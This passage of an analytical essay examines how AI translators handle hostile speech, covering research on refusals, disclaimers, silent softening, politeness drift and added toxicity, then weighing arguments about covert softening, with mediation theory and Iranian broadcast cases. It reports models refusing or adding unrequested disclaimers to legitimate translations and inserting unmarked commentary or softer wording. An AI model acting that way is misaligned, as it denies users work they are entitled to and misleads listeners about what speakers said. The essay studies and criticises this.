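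Refusals and disclaimers varied widely with the output language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. Gemma added disclaimers to 41.2% of its translations into English and to between 20% and 24% of those into the other languages. In a quarrel between a French speaker and a German speaker, Llama might therefore block the German speaker's words more often, unintentionally favoring one side. Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the disturbing text than in the language of the translation.

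Whether a model refuses or adds a disclaimer also depends partly on chance. Across all five models, 81% of the prompts never led to a refusal or disclaimer in three tries, 6% did every time, and 13% did once or twice. A police department that tests a translation system once with a threat and gets no refusal or disclaimer therefore learns little about what will happen the next time.

Developers can reduce refusals with a system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's request. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested several on Llama with 500 of the prompts, half of which had previously led to refusals or disclaimers. A single sentence telling the model it was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court halved the refusal rate. In a much longer prompt, the researchers explained that disturbing material was a legitimate part of the court's work and told the model not to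 refuse, soften or add warnings. Surprisingly, this prompt mainly reduced disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals. The researchers ran each system prompt only once and want a larger test to confirm the results.

These rates come from 100 extremely disturbing extracts, of which 89 concern sexual content or minors and 11 concern physical violence. None are in the category for insults and vulgar language, so the test shows little about how often the same models would refuse to translate an insult such as "You are a liar and the son of a liar."

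Training a model specifically for translation also reduces refusals. *Translate, then Detect*, a 2025 study from Meta, looked at whether moderators could find toxic comments in 17 languages by first translating them into English. It compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had extra training on translation examples, and the specially trained version refused less often in every language. People also checked a sample of the comments that the ordinary model had apparently refused, and found that the specially trained version had translated every comment in the sample.

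The automatic refusal counts in that study are rough. When people checked Levantine Arabic outputs that the detection program had flagged as refusals, only 40% were real refusals. The extra training also made toxic comments harder to detect in some less common languages, so a model that refuses less doesn't necessarily translate hostility better.

A model's refusal to translate can be mistaken for a translation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety filter whose developers used language models to translate harmful requests into many languages. One model replied with a refusal in Swahili, and the program meant to detect refusals accepted it as a translation because it looked for English phrases. If a synthetic voice said "I can't help with that" in Swahili during an argument, a Swahili-speaking listener would probably think the other person had said it.

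Older systems also refused to translate some text, sometimes ordinary sentences. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations in a standard test, and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. One sentence, about an apartment exploding as an official arrived, was translated into Polish, but a safety filter blocked the Czech version.

Some early models also inserted their own opinions. The GDELT Project, which monitors world news, complained in *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, an undated post from Joe Biden's presidency, that language models refused to translate mainstream articles and added commentary. In its example, a model translating a Russian statement about removing "Nazis" from Ukraine might add a sentence calling the claim false. The models rarely marked such additions, so a reader could think that the Russian government had contradicted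 itself. This makes an unmarked comment worse than a disclaimer, even if the comment is true. The post gives no figures and doesn't name the models.

### Evidence of silent softening

Few researchers have tested directly whether language models soften insults when they translate them. Most of the evidence comes from written online comments, not from subtitles or live speech.

Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to measure softening in the Swiss test by asking the judging models whether each answer had deliberately left out or toned down explicit details. For Llama, the rate was 0.2% in translations and 12.3% in summaries. The difference makes sense, because summaries, unlike translations, have to leave something out.

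The researchers nevertheless dropped the measure because the judges disagreed about which answers were softened. Their agreement on translations was 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score is so low partly because the judges rarely flagged anything, and with so few cases, a few disagreements lower it a lot. The small number of flags is some evidence that softening was rare in these translations, but the exact figure of 0.2% is unreliable.

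Another reason for caution is that the judges saw at most the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could have missed softening near the end of a long one. In addition, court rulings describe terrible acts in formal prose, so their tone leaves less to soften than a shouted insult would.

The closest direct test comes from Singapore. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (Ge, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to translate online comments from Singlish into Chinese, Malay and Tamil without losing their toxicity. Singlish is a creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and other languages, and its insults are often slang. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini up to 20 example translations that people had chosen for keeping the original tone. Annotators then rated 200 of its translations from 1 to 5 for how accurately they conveyed meaning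 and tone.

The averages were 4.09 for Malay and 3.83 for Chinese, but only 2.49 for Tamil. Annotators complained that the Tamil versions were often sanitized or emotionally flat even when the meaning was right. Insults came out softer and polite forms replaced colloquial ones, even though the examples were meant to prevent this.

The study shows that softening occurs in translation, but not how often. Ge and colleagues didn't count the softened insults or report separate ratings for hostile and harmless comments. Only two people rated the Tamil translations, and they gave even the human-approved examples an average of just 3.30. Like the interpreters who know only one word for "liar," the model may have lacked suitable insults, because many Singlish expressions have no direct Tamil equivalent.

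Human translators had a similar problem in this study. The volunteers who helped choose the examples came from public-sector organizations, and their discomfort with harmful content made them stricter about the wording of their own translations. An evaluator who compares a model's output with a human translation can therefore miss softening present in both.

### A pull toward neutral politeness

Translations can also lose force because models avoid extremes of tone. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied messages between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. For each language, the researchers trained a program on native speakers' ratings to score politeness from 0 (rude) to 1 (polite). They then measured the correlation between the scores of the originals and those of their translations.

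| Instruction to GPT-4 | Average over four target languages | Into Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Translate and preserve the style | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Translate, with examples by native writers of similar politeness | 0.70 | 0.70 |

GPT-4's translations into Japanese and Chinese also varied less in politeness than messages that Japanese and Chinese editors had written themselves. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, was 0.10 for the translations and 0.20 for the editors' messages. Very rude and very polite messages rarely kept their extreme scores when translated.

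Some of this narrowing may come from the scoring programs, which probably give few extreme scores. But the spread grew to 0.13 in Japanese and 0.15 in Chinese when GPT-4 received the examples, so the ordinary translations narrowed it more than necessary.

When translation pulls tone toward the middle, a rude speaker seems milder and an elaborately courteous opponent seems colder, so each gets a false idea of how the other is behaving. Politeness drift in rewriting goes in only one direction. GPT-4 is also an old model, and Wikipedia editors are rarely as rude as people in a real fight.

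In a newer test with small models, anger was among the emotions that became much harder to recognize after translation. Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, had three models translate thousands of English Reddit comments into German, French, Spanish, Italian or Polish and then back into English. Classifiers tried to recognize 22 emotions in the originals and the back-translations. They were scored from 0 to 100 on each emotion. For anger, the score depends on how many angry comments a classifier finds and how many others it wrongly labels as angry.

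On average, the score fell by only 2.9 to 4.9 points, depending on the model, the prompt and the classifier. Even with the best combination, the score for anger fell from about 57 to 47, the largest drop of any emotion in that combination. In the worst combination for each emotion, anger lost 15.7 points, less than desire (21.8) and fear (17.5). A single translation would probably lose less, since each comment was translated twice. A lower score also doesn't prove that the translation softened the comment, because a classifier can fail to recognize anger in a clumsy sentence that is still hostile.

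Asking the models to preserve emotion, tone and intensity made almost no difference on average, and two of the three did slightly worse with it. But the instruction could greatly change individual translations. Under the plain prompt, Google's Gemma 2 replaced one comment with a description of it as "a curse-laden and offensive phrase" that was best not translated. With the added instruction, it translated the whole insult, including the swearing. Gemma also translated a comment about a tasteless joke under the plain prompt but refused to translate it with the added instruction.

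### When the model misses the insult

A translation can lose hostility because the system didn't understand it. Chinese internet users sometimes write an obscenity about the reader's mother with harmless characters that sound similar, to get past censors. In an example from *A Multi-task Learning Framework for Evaluating Machine Translation of Emotion-loaded User-generated Content* (2024), Google Translate and ChatGPT missed the swear word, and the anger disappeared from their translations.

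Such failures were common in older systems. Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts*, found that about half of Google Translate's English versions of emotional Chinese posts didn't preserve the emotion. Common causes included words with several meanings, negation and abbreviations. Some translations reversed the emotion. *Challenges in Translation of Emotions in Multilingual User-Generated Content* (2021) describes an Arabic tweet in which Twitter's translation changed "this amount of happiness" to "this amount of anger", and another case where anger became joy.

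The listener loses the same information whether a model misses a disguised obscenity or recognizes it and replaces it with something milder, but the remedies differ. The first problem requires teaching the model more slang, and the second requires different training or instructions.

*Translate, then Detect* offers indirect evidence that much hostility survives translation. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of a translation system and an English toxicity classifier separated toxic from harmless comments better than the best available classifier that read the original language but hadn't been trained on the same kind of data. That result would be unlikely if translation had removed most of the hostility.

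However, this method can't show whether the insults became milder, because it measures how often a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. Suppose a vicious insult would score a hypothetical 0.9 in a faithful translation but scores 0.5 in a softened one. It still ranks above a remark about the weather that scores 0.1, so the method counts the pair as correctly ranked in both cases.

### Added toxicity and how Meta measures it

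Added toxicity is the best-measured of the four failures, partly because companies have a strong reason to avoid it. When a user's friendly greeting appears as an attack, as in the 2017 Facebook arrest, the company's own software has misrepresented that user. Meta's translation researchers have measured this kind of error since they released a model for 200 languages in 2022. They count offensive language as an error only if it wasn't in the source, because a system that removed all of it would also misrepresent people who meant to offend.

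The latest version of their measure comes from Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, which describes translation models for more than 1,600 languages. A classifier gives the source and the translation a raw toxicity score, which can be any positive or negative number. Zero corresponds to a 50% probability that the text is toxic, and lower scores mean lower probabilities. The classifier scores some languages higher than others even when the text is harmless, so the researchers subtract each language's average score for harmless sentences:

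added toxicity = (translation's score − target language's average) − (source's score − source language's average)

They flag a translation if the result is above a threshold and the translation has more than a 20% probability of being toxic. They chose the threshold so that about 5% of the harmless sentence pairs in their test set would exceed it.

In an example with invented numbers, harmless sentences have an average toxicity score of −4 in both languages, and the threshold for added toxicity is 2. A greeting scores −4, but its translation is an attack and scores 1. The added toxicity is (1 + 4) − (−4 + 4) = 5, which is above the threshold, and the translation has a 73% probability of being toxic, so the system flags it.

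If the source is an insult that scores 1 and the translation is a courteous sentence that scores −4, the result is (−4 + 4) − (1 + 4) = −5, and the translation's probability of being toxic is about 2%. The system doesn't flag the translation, although all the hostility is gone. This rule never flags a translation that softens an insult, however much it softens it.

Across 207 languages, Alastruey and colleagues flagged added toxicity in at most 1.1% of the translations from any of the four systems they compared. The rate for their main model was 0.52% for translations into English and 0.06% for translations out of English. They conclude that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source, but their test can't support that. All the test sentences were harmless, so the test couldn't show whether a model softens hostile text. They also note that such sentences may not be very good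 at provoking added toxicity.

Researchers could apply the same formula to hostile source sentences and look for large negative values. The classifier's errors would still limit the accuracy of the result, particularly in languages where it has little training data.

A translation can also make a text harsher without adding anything a toxicity classifier would flag. Leventhal, who runs an AI lab in Mali, used ChatGPT to translate a Dutch newspaper article about the lab into French. The article said that French people had been arrested several times in Mali on suspicion of espionage. In ChatGPT's version, "more and more" French people were being arrested. Google Translate kept the original sense of that phrase but changed "suddenly" to "brutally" in the previous sentence.

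Leventhal's explanation is that "more and more" is a stock phrase in French reporting on security, so the model gave it a high probability in an article about spies and a military government. He also suspects that preference training rewards text that sounds natural, even when it is less exact. This is a single example, and his explanation is untested. If he is right, the tendency toward typical wording can soften an unusual insult, but it can also make a neutral sentence more alarming when alarming phrases are typical of the subject.

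### Profanity masking

Profanity masking can remove swear words from a conversation even when the translation model is faithful. It replaces them with asterisks or deletes them, usually by checking the text against a list. It can act on the transcript before translation or on the translated text afterward. If the speech recognizer masks a swear word, the translation model has to guess the word or leave it out. Where masking is on by default, it affects every conversation until somebody changes the setting.

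Masking misses much of what people find offensive. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022), which discusses automatic translation at international meetings, describes a speech recognizer that misheard a sentence beginning with "Mister" and produced "As for my girl, she is the floor of yours." The result is rather offensive, but it has no bad word for a filter to find. A word list would also miss the elder's insult because it contains no swear word.

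At important meetings, a human operator can remove offensive mistranslations instead. Ideally, each target language would have its own operator, because an offensive word may appear in only some of the translations. Organizers can also warn participants in advance that the translation is automatic and may contain offensive errors. This notice doesn't single out one speaker's words, as a disclaimer on a particular remark would.

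The way a swear word is masked determines whether people can tell that it was softened. Asterisks on a screen show that somebody swore, though not how badly, whereas a deleted word leaves no trace. A synthetic voice can't pronounce asterisks, so it needs a beep or a short spoken note to convey the same information. Anyone who tests a translating body camera with insults should check the masking settings first, or they could attribute softening to the translation model when a filter in the speech recognizer caused it.

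## The arguments for and against softening

A developer who can switch off a profanity filter, or train a model to keep insults at full strength, still has to decide whether to do so. The usual case for softening has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hostile words make conflicts worse.
2. Speakers often regret their hostile words.
3. The interpreter can judge which words matter.
4. Therefore a milder rendering serves both sides.

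The conclusion needs all three premises, and even then it doesn't quite follow, because a calmer conversation may benefit one side much more than the other. If an interpreter softens a tenant's angry words, the landlord has a pleasant visit, but the tenant may have to wait another winter for repairs.

### Whether hostile words make conflicts worse

Some of the best evidence comes from *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023). In October 2022, the researchers recruited 1,574 people to chat online about American gun laws with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Before some of that person's messages went out, the assistant suggested three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one only made the message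 more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit one, or keep the original.

Writers accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation on questions such as whether they had felt heard. In chats long enough for at least one suggestion, these ratings were 4 percentage points higher than in comparable chats without the assistant. The partners also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents, and about 6 points higher in full-length chats. The assistant didn't change anyone's opinion about guns. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, the benefits had disappeared.

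These results support the premise, but the gains were small and the strangers had little to lose. The assistant also added acknowledgment and agreement, so the improvement may not have come from removing rudeness. Argyle and colleagues checked that the rewordings stayed on the same topics, but this doesn't show that the rewordings were as forceful as the originals.

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied calmer conversations, in which participants discussed a policy issue in a messaging app. Some could use smart replies, the short ready-made answers that such apps suggest. Google's tend to be cheerful. In the first experiment, with 219 pairs, smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages. People rated partners who used more smart replies as more cooperative, felt closer to them, and wrote more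 positive messages to them.

The second experiment, with 291 pairs, compared positive, negative and Google's own suggestions with no suggestions. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive ones, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers looked only at what people had written themselves. Together, the two experiments are mixed evidence that one person's tone spreads to the other.

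No one in either study faced an armed opponent. In a serious conflict, hostile words can also prevent a fight, as when the leader withdraws because he has heard the elder's threat unsoftened.

A language model can try to calm a quarrel without changing what anyone said. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) has models follow online flame wars, judge where the conversation is going wrong, and step in openly with a message of their own. Part of the evaluation relies on simulated users, so it can't establish how real people would respond when angry. But the approach shows that someone can accept that hostile words can escalate a conflict without accepting softened renderings.

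### Whether speakers regret what they said

People do regret things they say in anger. The acceptance rate in the gun-law chats suggests that many will choose milder wording if they see it before sending their message. However, participants rejected about a third of the suggestions, and an interpreter who softens a remark without asking can't know whether the speaker would have rejected that change too.

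*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found a conflict between what people choose and what they say they want. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs of political opinion, then edited an AI model's version until it reflected their views. Supporters of softening can point out that the writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Opponents can reply that most of the writers, when asked which kinds of change would be acceptable, disliked the idea of AI altering how their emotions or political opinions came across.

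Regret also comes too late to justify a softer rendering. Even if the elder is sorry on Saturday, he meant his ultimatum when he gave it, and the leader had to decide by Friday. Softening can even make peace harder, because an apology for an insult the leader never heard will only confuse him. Herbert's advice doesn't apply here, because it concerns phrases that go further than the speaker intended, not words he meant and later regretted.

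### Whether the interpreter can judge which words matter

An interpreter has seconds to decide whether a word matters, and usually knows less about the quarrel than either party. The interpreter at the well doesn't know whether the leader's father was accused of lying years ago. If he was, "son of a liar" might be the most important phrase in the speech.

The record of human interpreters gives little reason for confidence in softening. Bartłomiejczyk warns people who rely on conference interpreters that offensive remarks tend to lose their force, and that nobody can predict what will happen to any particular one. If an interpreter drops an insult because the speaker talked too fast, the insult may still have mattered.

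Language models have more time for some tasks, but they can also remove the point along with the hostility. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024) used AI to reword hostile replies in political arguments to sound more receptive, and it lists several rewordings that contradict the original. One commenter's claim that Democrats hate America was changed to agreement that both parties love the country. In an argument about handcuffed children, a reply calling someone a racist was changed to one that began with an expression of shared horror. Because these are examples of failures from an older study, they don't indicate how often current models make such mistakes, but they show how easily an attempt to sound receptive turns into agreement.

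A supporter of softening can answer by limiting it to insults, so the leader still hears the elder's full ultimatum. This limit requires much less judgment from the interpreter. But it still assumes that the leader doesn't need to know how much the elder despises him, which could affect whether he trusts the elder to keep an agreement.

### Sparing the listener abuse

The listener may simply not want to hear the insult, whatever effect it has on the conflict. This gives a separate argument:

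1. Abuse hurts the person who hears it.
2. The listener gains nothing from hearing the exact words.
3. Therefore the interpreter should tone them down.

Hearing slurs through an interpreter is harmful, especially for someone like a benefits clerk who might hear them every day. A person who shared the speaker's language would have to put up with them, but that isn't a good reason to impose them on everyone else. If a language barrier happens to protect people from abuse, they may want to keep that protection.

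Whether the exact words are useful depends on the listener. A clerk who wants to finish the interview may not need them, but a clerk who wants to file a harassment complaint does, and so does a tenant deciding whether it is safe to open the door. The interpreter can't tell from the insult what the listener needs, but can ask, as the Norwegian interpreter did by telling listeners about "bad words" and letting them decide. The argument therefore supports giving listeners a choice, not softening words without telling them.

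### The case against covert softening

The opposing argument runs as follows:

1. Speakers are entitled to their own words.
2. Listeners need to know how angry or committed the other side is.
3. Hidden changes destroy trust once somebody discovers them.
4. One AI system that serves millions of people repeats the same bias everywhere.
5. Therefore an AI interpreter should not soften covertly.

Each of these premises is a separate reason for the conclusion, so the argument against softening can still hold if one or two of them are false. The argument for softening fails if any of its premises is false, because its conclusion depends on all of them together.

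Speakers are entitled to their own words mainly because they are responsible for them. The elder will have to answer for his ultimatum, so he should decide how it sounds. A supporter of softening might reply that speakers care more about results than wording, and that some employ interpreters for this reason. Ewandro Magalhães, a former chief interpreter in the UN system, explains in an article for the American Translators Association that heads of state bring their own interpreters partly to convey a message as they intended it, which may differ from how they said it.

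That fairly describes a president's personal interpreter, who has read the briefing and whom the president can dismiss. A driver at a traffic stop didn't choose the officer's body camera and can't give it background information. The gun-law experiment respected the speaker's entitlement, since every writer saw the rewordings and picked one or none. Softening is compatible with this premise if the speaker approves it, but covert softening happens without that approval.

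### How a mediator can prevent a war by hiding information

The usual answer to the premise about listeners' needs is that peacemakers hide things all the time. Game theory partly supports this. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) prove in *Mediation and Peace* that a mediator who deliberately blurs information can sometimes make war less likely than direct talks would.

In one model of conflict, two sides dispute something worth 1, and a war would destroy part of it. Each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. A strong side would rather fight a weak opponent than accept an equal split.

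Suppose the elder and the leader are each strong with a probability of 1/2 (the numbers in this example are invented). A fight would reduce the value of the well from 1 to 0.7. A strong side would take all 0.7 from a weak one, while equally matched sides would get 0.35 each. Both men privately tell a mediator whether they are strong or weak. For these numbers, the formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the following best rule for the mediator:

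| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak side 62.5% of the time, and an equal split 37.5% of the time |
| Both strong | Recommends an equal split half the time; otherwise gives up, and they fight |

The mediator can't force anyone to accept. A strong side that gets an equal split would prefer to fight if it knew its opponent was weak, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. But the mediator also recommends equal splits to two strong sides, so the probability that the opponent is weak is only 3/7. The expected value of fighting is therefore

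3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5

This is no better than the equal split, so the strong side has no reason to refuse it.

The rule also removes the incentive to bluff. A weak side that claims to be strong may get 0.7 from another weak side. But if its opponent is strong, the mediator may give up, and the bluffer gets nothing from the fight that follows. On average, a weak side gets 0.4375 whether it lies or tells the truth.

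Both sides are strong a quarter of the time, and the mediator gives up in half of those cases, so the chance of war is 12.5%. In direct talks, a weak side that admits its weakness to a strong one always has to settle for 0.3, so it has more reason to bluff, and only a greater risk of war can discourage bluffing. In the best honest outcome of direct talks, two sides that both claim to be strong fight 80% of the time, and the overall chance of war is 20%.

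Hörner and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a mediator without any power of enforcement can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement. The results depend on several conditions:

- Both sides report to the mediator privately, and the mediator keeps the reports confidential.
- The mediator is unbiased and has no information of its own.
- The mediator can commit to giving up in some cases, even when a deal may still be possible.
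- Both sides know the mediator's rule.

If the mediator can't commit to giving up, mediation may be no better than direct talks. Even when all these conditions are met, mediation beats direct talks only if war would be very destructive or the chance of facing a strong opponent is moderate. In the example, that chance has to be between 40% and about 57%.

Whether mediation helps also depends on the kind of secret. Hörner and colleagues point out that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for private mediation when they modeled sides that were unsure about each other's costs of war, not about who would win. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) deals with disputes in which only one side has information to send. A trusted mediator never does harm in that model, but adds nothing to sufficiently long direct talks if the receiver has only two possible actions. The leader is in this position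 if he can only keep his men at the well or withdraw them.

### What happened when people tried it

The mediator's advantage didn't appear in a laboratory test. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had pairs of people negotiate over a shared resource, either directly or through a computer that followed the best rule from a slightly simplified version of the model. The researchers explained the rule to everyone beforehand. People were more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to each other, as the theory predicts, but they didn't reach peaceful settlements more often than when they negotiated directly.

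Part of the reason is that the rule leaves no room for error. In the well example, a strong side that gets an equal split is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If one weak side in 20 claims to be strong, an opponent who gets an equal split is slightly more likely to be weak, and the expected value of fighting rises from 0.5 to about 0.501. A strong side that cares only about its expected share should then fight.

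People in the experiment refused less often than this logic implies, but often enough to cancel the benefit. Each person lost very little by their mistakes, so they had little incentive to correct them. Casella and colleagues tested a game about dividing a resource, without insults or real danger, and professional mediators have other skills. Still, if the benefit of blurring by a known rule is lost this easily, we have little reason to expect much from an interpreter's improvised version.

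### Why the theorem does not cover a covert interpreter

An interpreter who softens covertly doesn't meet the theorem's most important conditions. The elder is speaking to the leader, not confiding in the interpreter, so the interpreter has no private report of the elder's strength and can't reward him for an honest one. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) identifies this ability to reward honesty as one source of a mediator's power, since what a party learns from the mediator can depend on what it reports. The interpreter also can't threaten to give up if both men claim to be strong.

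Secrecy is an even bigger problem because it can give the listener a false belief. In the mediation example, a strong side that gets an equal split estimates a 3/7 chance that its opponent is weak, and over many disputes that estimate is correct. The mediator has left that side uncertain but hasn't misled it. The leader at the well, however, mistakes the softened ultimatum for the elder's own words, so he underestimates the danger every time.

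The mediator prevents wars mainly by hiding one side's weakness from a stronger opponent. An interpreter who softens a threat instead hides strength or resolve, which may encourage a weak side to stand its ground against an opponent it can't beat.

An interpreter could meet one of the conditions by announcing the rule in advance, and consent may resolve several other objections. But an interpreter who also collects confidential reports and recommends settlements has become a mediator, and both sides should be able to decide whether they want one.

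### Two altered broadcasts in Iran

On September 19, 2017, Donald Trump gave his first speech to the UN General Assembly as US president. Nima Chitsaz interpreted it live into Persian for Iranian state television. Trump called Iran an "economically depleted rogue state whose chief exports are violence, bloodshed and chaos." Chitsaz rendered this as "In our opinion, the life of Iranians could be better," according to the BBC's *Iranian interpreter defends Trump speech omissions*. When Trump said that, apart from American military power, Iran's leaders feared their own people most, Chitsaz said that the US military was strong and that the Iranian people were strong too.

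*Iran translator mocked for soft-balling Trump speech*, an AFP news agency report published by The Guardian Nigeria, matches the "rogue state" line with a different Persian sentence, about Iran wanting to destroy Israel. In simultaneous interpreting, it can be hard to tell which sentence was meant to translate which. According to both reports, most of the attack was missing.

Chitsaz said that he had left out remarks that were untrue and against his country, and that viewers could hear the English in the background. But only viewers who knew English could understand it, and they didn't need an interpreter. Viewers mocked him online, and one told him, "You were only translating." Even ISNA, a semi-official Iranian news agency, said that the episode would further erode trust in the country's media and drive people to Persian channels run by exiles. Another viewer, who called Trump stupid, wanted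 the full version so that people could better judge him.

In his article for the American Translators Association, Magalhães accepts that such changes would be unforgivable from a UN staff interpreter. He defends Chitsaz because, he argues, an interpreter for a state-controlled channel was probably not free to be neutral. He writes that Chitsaz had very specific instructions, but Chitsaz himself said he made the decision in the heat of the moment. Even if Magalhães is right and the broadcaster is to blame instead of the interpreter, viewers were no better informed.

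The softer version didn't calm the governments' quarrel. The next day, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Rouhani Chastises Trump in UN Speech*, Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, told the same assembly that it had heard "ignorant, absurd and hateful rhetoric." He had access to the original, so the broadcast doesn't show whether softening between the two leaders would have helped. It hid the original wording only from ordinary viewers who didn't know English, since the state's English-language channel had carried the speech unedited.

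In the other case, an Iranian interpreter redirected hostile words rather than softening them. On August 30, 2012, Egypt's president, Mohamed Morsi, told a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Tehran that the government of Syria, an ally of Iran, had lost its legitimacy. The Syrian delegates walked out. People who followed the speech in Persian on state television instead heard Morsi criticize Bahrain, a monarchy that Iran had condemned for its treatment of Shiite protesters.

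Bahrain protested to Iran's chargé d'affaires and demanded an apology. The head of Iran's state broadcaster called the change a "verbal mistake" on a single channel, according to Reuters' *Bahrain slams Iran over Morsy speech translation*. The Los Angeles Times' *Egypt president criticized Syria; Iranian viewers hear ‘Bahrain’* (2012) supports this explanation somewhat, reporting that the state's English and Arabic channels carried the correct version. But the Egypt Independent reported that the interpreter made the change every time Morsi mentioned Syria, and also turned "Arab Spring" into "Islamist Awakening." An interpreter might confuse two countries once, but it is hard to explain a series of changes as a slip when they all favor the Iranian government's view. The state news agency's report also left out Morsi's criticism of Syria.

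This rendering softened the speech toward Syria and sharpened it toward Bahrain, so it started a quarrel with a country that Morsi hadn't mentioned. It also angered its audience. One reader of an Iranian news site called it a great insult to viewers.

### Trust in undiscovered and disclosed changes

Both Iranian interpreters worked on broadcasts that thousands of bilingual people could check. A supporter of softening might say that most interpreted conversations are private, so nobody will discover the changes and no trust will be lost. Undiscovered changes can even increase trust. Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and that the more the AI had distorted the writing, the more it persuaded them.

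Even if this reply is right, the arrangement works only as long as people are deceived. A single discovery would also do more damage than the reply implies. A listener who learns that one threat was softened has reason to doubt all of that interpreter's renderings, including the accurate ones. If the interpreter is an AI system, everyone who uses it has the same reason for doubt.

Disclosure has drawbacks too. In Hohenstein and colleagues' first experiment, people who suspected their partners of using smart replies rated them as less cooperative and felt less close to them, even after the researchers controlled for how many the partners had actually used. Suspected and actual use were only weakly correlated (0.22). The result doesn't prove that suspicion caused the lower ratings, because people may be quicker to suspect a partner they already dislike. According to *Explaining the Reputational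 Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), a message with an AI label gives readers less information about the sender's moral character. The sender may therefore get little credit for being courteous if the reader thinks the courtesy came from a machine.

People who know an AI system is involved may also use it as a scapegoat. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes an experiment in which people tended to blame the AI when a conversation went badly. This could help two opponents save face, since each can pretend that an insult was a translation error. But it is dangerous if a listener dismisses a real threat in the same way.

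### The same bias in millions of conversations

Röttger and colleagues give the best evidence that competing AI systems can share a bias. They compared Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and asked more than 10,000 readers to judge the writers of paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing which writers had AI help. Readers rated the AI-assisted writers 3.7 points less angry on a 100-point scale, but 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Together, these changes could make opponents seem calmer to each other than they are, but further from compromise.

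The three models had effects of almost the same average size, and when two of them significantly changed the same quality, they changed it in the same direction. Writers also seemed more alike when they had AI help than when they used their own words. The effects were weaker but still present when a model only had to rewrite a complete paragraph. The study covered political opinions in English, so it doesn't show that the models would have such similar effects when they translate insults.

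The scale of AI interpreting is, by itself, a weaker objection to softening than it sounds. Human interpreters in the European Parliament also softened or removed most insults, and hiding a thousand threats does as much harm whether one system does it or a thousand interpreters do. A developer can also correct a system with an update, while retraining a profession takes years.

The more serious problem is that errors in copies of the same system are correlated. If the elder and the leader each bring a device running the same model, both devices may soften the ultimatum in the same way. The leader could then compare the two translations and feel sure that he has heard the elder correctly. Two human interpreters could make the same mistake, but they would be less likely to choose the same mild words.

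An update also helps only if somebody measures the bias and the developer wants to remove it. Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to change how people come across, but this had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the shift toward extreme opinions. Steering them with specially trained reward models did, but users then liked the results less. A company that sells AI interpreting could face the same tradeoff, since its customers may prefer a product that makes everyone sound more reasonable.

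## Open softening: disclosure, consent and who decides

A company can sell an interpreter that makes people sound calmer without deceiving anybody, as long as the softening is open, meaning that both the speaker and the listener know about it. If the leader at the well has asked for milder renderings and the elder doesn't know, the softening is covert, because the elder wrongly thinks the leader heard his insult.

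Whether an interpreter discloses softening usually matters more than how much they soften. An interpreter who tells the leader "He has insulted your father, and I'm leaving out the words" has removed a lot, but the leader can ask for the words. The leader has no reason to ask about a smaller change, such as "Friday" becoming "the end of the week", if the interpreter doesn't mention it.

A general announcement is not enough, though. Suppose an interpreter says at the start that it turns threats into polite requests, and 10 of every 100 polite requests the leader hears were originally threats. The leader can't tell which, so he gives each a 10% chance of being a threat. In the earlier example, he should give up the well only if he thinks the chance of attack is above 40%, so he stays all 100 times, including the 10 times when the elder threatened him. He also becomes a little suspicious of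 the 90 sincere requests. If the interpreter instead marks each remark it softens, the leader knows which 10 were threats.

### Consent by the speaker, the listener or both

A speaker who approves a milder wording has changed what he wants to say, and the interpreter can render the new version faithfully. The listener may misjudge the speaker's temper, but the same thing happens when someone deletes an angry draft and sends a calmer email. The speaker's consent therefore settles the complaint that the interpreter put words in his mouth, but it does little to help a listener who needs to know how angry the other side is.

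A listener can choose not to hear abuse, just as he can hang up the phone, but he can't choose what the speaker said. If he asks for no insults, the interpreter should mark where it left one out, not attribute a friendlier sentence to the speaker. He is also in a poor position to refuse threats in advance, because he doesn't know what he would be missing.

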